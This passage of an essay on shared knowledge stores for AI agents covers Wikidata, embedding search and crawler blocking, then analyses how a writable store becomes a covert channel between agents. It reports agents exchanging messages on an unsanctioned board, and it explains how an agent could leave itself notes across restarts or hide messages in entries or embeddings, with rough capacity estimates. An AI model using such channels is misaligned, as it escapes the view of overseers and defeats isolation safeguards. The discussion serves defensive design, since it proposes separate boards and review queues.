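Wikidata, the Wikimedia movement's public database of facts, is probably the closest existing example of an open store with the properties Drexler wants. Anyone can read it and almost anyone can edit it. A statement can have references, dates and a rank that marks it as preferred or deprecated, so an editor could keep a bridge's old 40-tonne limit with its end date and mark the 30-tonne limit as the current one.

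Wikidata has been hard for language models to search because a program needed to know the right name or write a query in a special language. Wikimedia's German chapter has been working on this through the Wikidata Embedding Project, which computes embeddings for Wikidata's entries so that software can search them by meaning. A search for "heavy lorry crossing" might lead to a bridge's entry even if the entry contains none of those words. The project's public version appeared in October 2025 and also supports MCP.

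The embeddings serve only as an index, as in ordinary RAG. The search returns the public statement itself, so people can still correct it in one place, and the project can replace the encoder without losing any facts.

#### Who pays for the upkeep

Wikidata and Wikipedia depend on people to notice when something changes. AI systems can use those people's work without sending visitors to the sites. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites, reported that human page views had fallen and that automated programs caused most of its most expensive traffic. These programs read large numbers of obscure pages, which cost more to deliver because the servers keep ready-made copies only of popular pages.

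If fewer people visit the encyclopedia, it could have fewer volunteers and donors, though readers still benefit from it when an assistant gives them the right answer. Over time, mistakes may remain because the people who would have spotted them have gone elsewhere. Few people click through from a chatbot to its sources, so assistants are unlikely to bring in many new editors.

Commercial publishers can also close their sites to AI companies' crawlers. Many now ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, and some enforce this with technical blocks or paywalls. They have good reason to protect work that costs money to produce. But if careful publishers close their sites while propaganda and advertising stay open, assistants that rely on the open web will read worse sources. Licensing deals can reopen a publisher's pages to one developer,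 but they leave smaller developers with less.

Stores that machines maintain have this problem too. An agent can merge a news report into a wiki for a few cents, but someone still has to report the news. In the case of the bridge, an engineer had to find the corrosion, because refining the old documents would never have revealed it.

### A store that agents can write to

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board inside a shared package repository, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR.

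A store that agents can write to is also a channel between them, whether or not its builders meant it to be. Hearsay-II's designers, Erman and colleagues, relied on this, using the blackboard both to hold the current state of the work and to carry messages that started other programs. These messages were harmless in their system because the programs could do little with them except improve a guess about speech.

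For more capable agents, a lasting shared store weakens some of Drexler's own safeguards. His 2015 plan restarts each specialist from a saved copy so that it carries nothing from one task to the next. If the specialist can write to a lasting store, it can leave itself a note before the restart and read it afterwards. In his 2019 report, he argues that a component can't pass on information it never received. That still holds, but a service that can read a shared store may receive information from any service that can write to it, even if the engineers never connected the two.

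How much information an agent can pass on through a shared store depends on what it may write there. Suppose the route planner can only set a bridge's load limit to a whole number of tonnes from 1 to 64. Each entry then holds at most 6 bits, so all 200 bridges together hold 1,200 bits, about as much as 150 characters of plain text. To use that capacity, the planner would have to enter false limits, which the engineers would soon notice. A free-text remark of 500 characters holds 4,000 bits, and nobody would be surprised to find words in it. A single full embedding can hold about four times as much, and people cannot read it. The latent stores that Drexler prefers would thus let agents pass on the most information with the least chance of people discovering it.

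#### Agreement on a shared board

The channel also affects work in which no agent misbehaves. Drexler wants systems to judge claims by whether independent sources agree, but agents that read one another's conclusions are not independent. In Han and Zhang's experiments, all the agents reached a consensus on 89.8% of general-knowledge questions and 29.4% of mathematics problems. They had read the same board before they agreed, so a consensus of ten agents may be little better evidence than the opinion of the first one to write.

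Salemi and colleagues avoided this with a small change to the blackboard. All the helpers can read the main agent's requests, but they write their answers to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so no helper can influence another or pass it a message through its answers. The road authority could do the same when it asks three services to estimate a bridge's strength, and compare the estimates before adding any to the store.

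An operator can apply the same principle to a lasting store. Most services only need to read it. Those with something to add can write to a waiting area that other services can't see, where a person or a separate program checks the entry, its source and its author before it becomes visible. The check would also catch some planted text, but it would not stop an agent from hiding a message in an otherwise correct entry. It also slows down the accumulation that makes a shared store attractive. An hour's delay while an engineer checks an entry like a load limit seems acceptable, but a single Kosmos run produces thousands of intermediate findings, and having people review every one would take longer than the run.
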